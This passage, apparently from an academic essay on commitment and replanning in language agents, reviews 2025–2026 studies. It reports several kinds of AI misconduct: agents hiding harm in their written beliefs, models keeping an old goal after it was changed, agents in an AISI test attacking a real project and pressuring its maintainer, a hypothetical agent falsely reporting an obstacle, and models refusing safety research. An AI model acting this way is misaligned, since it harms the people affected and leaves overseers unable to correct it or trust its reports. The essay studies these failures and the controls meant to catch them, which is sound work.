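where τ is the time of planning, t is the present and δ is a threshold. This avoids Cariani's objection to fixed schedules, because the agent responds to changes in its surroundings. But the amount of change is not always a good guide to its importance. A delivery robot might replan because fifty pedestrians had moved, yet keep its plan when a single bridge closed.

An agent can also repair part of a plan instead of replacing the whole plan. In the model from *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), the advantage of repairing over replanning shrinks steadily as the disruption grows, so there is at most one level of disruption at which the agent should switch from repairing to replanning.

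*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* proposed the adoption filters, execution monitors and reconsideration policies for language agents. It illustrates such controls with an agent that looks after electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model generates a possible diagnosis and next steps. Other components check these against rules and test them in a simulation, after which the agent may make a reversible cut to the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the agent takes no action and calls a person. Stopping is therefore the default, whereas IRMA's compatibility filter would normally discard the option to stop.

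Fan and Lan propose going further by giving a separate governor control over the agent's intentions. The model could suggest abandoning a task or trying another method, but the governor would decide. The governor would also separate the choice of method from the choice of goal, so that an agent could change its method without quietly changing its goal. Fan and Lan have not tested this design, and they list ways it could fail, including holding on to outdated commitments and switching back and forth.

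### What the experiments measured

Simply telling a model to commit itself seems to achieve little. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports an experiment with ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. The agent answered 100 questions ten times each under three conditions: with a commitment prompt, with neutral text of the same length, and with no added text. Its behaviour varied less with the commitment prompt than with the neutral text, but the difference between the commitment prompt and no added text was not statistically significant. The experiment found no evidence that the commitment prompt made the answers more accurate.

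More elaborate control can help a great deal, though not everywhere. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares a ReAct agent with one that uses search. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4:

| Tasks | ReAct | ReAct, at least one success in three tries | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household jobs (ALFWorld) | 44% | 60% | 92% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 46% | 59% | 58% |
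| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 38% | 51% | 40% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 6% | 8% | 6% |

Search did far better than three ordinary ReAct attempts on the household jobs, but hardly better than one on the software repairs. The three-try figures overstate how well ReAct would work in practice, because a user would have to know which attempt had succeeded.

These experiments measure how well agents perform, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument depends on whether an agent's words match its actions. For example, an assistant might promise to send a reminder on Friday but not schedule one. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests for this mismatch by checking whether the agent also used a tool that could fulfil its promise. An agent that scheduled the reminder for the wrong day would still pass.

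### Whether the written reasoning controls the action

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of a 2023 experiment in which models gave plausible reasons for answers that a hint in the prompt had actually influenced, but it did not worry them much, partly because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Later work has examined the connection between reasoning and action more directly.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. The move it preferred typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also explicitly stated its choice in the text. In all but one of these, its preference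 had settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

The model had therefore effectively made its decision before it wrote the sentence announcing it, but its written reasoning still affected the choice. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from another decision, its choice tended to follow that reasoning. Someone who reads the text can thus learn a good deal about what is driving the action.

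Okcu and colleagues also measured how well the model's actions fitted its beliefs. They estimated its beliefs about the maze from its internal activity and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is

R = max EV(a) − EV(chosen action)

where EV(a) is the expected value of action a according to those beliefs and values, and the maximum is over the four possible moves. A gap of zero means that the model took the best action by its own lights. On average, the gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 afterwards. Reasoning brought actions closer to beliefs but left a considerable gap. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves correctly even after reasoning. The failures themselves are easier to interpret. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way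 and still chose to walk into it.

This fits the more general conclusion of Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but think it remains open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough to credit them with beliefs and desires. If both are right, a language agent may have one belief in its files and a different one inside the model, and neither may reliably control its behaviour.

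*MemeEconomy* (2026) tested agents that write their output in an explicit BDI format. The agents choose memes to post on Reddit, where popular posts earn karma points. In each round, an agent writes down its beliefs about the available memes, including whether they are harmful, then its priorities, and finally which meme it will post and where. Under low pressure, an agent might acknowledge the harm every time it chose a harmful meme. When the prompt presented the task as a matter of survival, the agent chose harmful memes more often and stopped recording the harm.

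Anyone who read only the belief entries would think the agent had improved. The researchers discovered the change by comparing the entries with the agent's choices. They treat the entries as evidence about behaviour but do not assume that they reflect the model's real reasoning. A BDI format makes this comparison easier but does not ensure that the entries are true.

### Drifting from a goal, and refusing to leave it

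Language agents can also lose track of a goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. An agent might be told to maximise profit, for example, while employees and investors sent it messages urging it to reduce emissions instead. All four models drifted from their instructions to some extent, although one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens in the hardest test.

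Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right investments − wrong investments) / total budget

An agent scores 0 if it puts its whole budget into the right companies and 1 if it puts it all into the wrong ones. All the newer models stayed at or near 0 over 30 rounds, but when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, many continued its mistake. Some recognised the correct goal and still failed to pursue it. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across settings.

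Arike and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to continue patterns in the text they have read. This would be a basic difference from a BDI program, which uses its stored beliefs to check the conditions of its plans but does not imitate them. For a language agent, a record of past actions is also an example of how to act, so a harness that preserves this record may lead the agent to repeat its errors.

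The opposite failure, in which an agent keeps pursuing its old goal after its written goal is changed, matters more for correcting an agent. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in their standing instructions to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

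These models are about a year old, so their exact results are weak evidence about current ones. Menon and colleagues also warn that greater resistance to goal drift may make an agent harder to correct.

### Failures in more capable agents

Persistence has caused problems outside simulations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused internal access, developed new tests and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited use. The company observes that a persistent model can solve harder problems but also has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

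A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a more serious case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine cybersecurity test on 28 July 2026 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of them, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. The agents had internet access, and AISI had deliberately disabled some safeguards for the test.

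According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. A single-minded agent drops an intention when it no longer believes success is possible. That rule offers little protection with an inventive agent, which can nearly always think of something else to try. A limit on time or permitted methods would have to stop it earlier.

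AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that, before the incident, it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). A designer who writes rules for an adoption filter faces the same difficulty, because it is easy to leave out a rule that seems unnecessary.

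A rule for dropping impossible goals could also let an agent drop a goal it can achieve. Suppose a coding agent objects to a task, abandons a working solution and reports an obstacle that does not exist. If the governor that Fan and Lan propose accepted the report, it would let the agent drop the task. To detect the false report, the governor would need independent evidence, for example from running the abandoned solution itself.

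A model that objects to a task may refuse openly instead of hiding its objection. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part. An agent that refuses openly gets less work done, but people can see that it has dropped the goal and decide what to do next.
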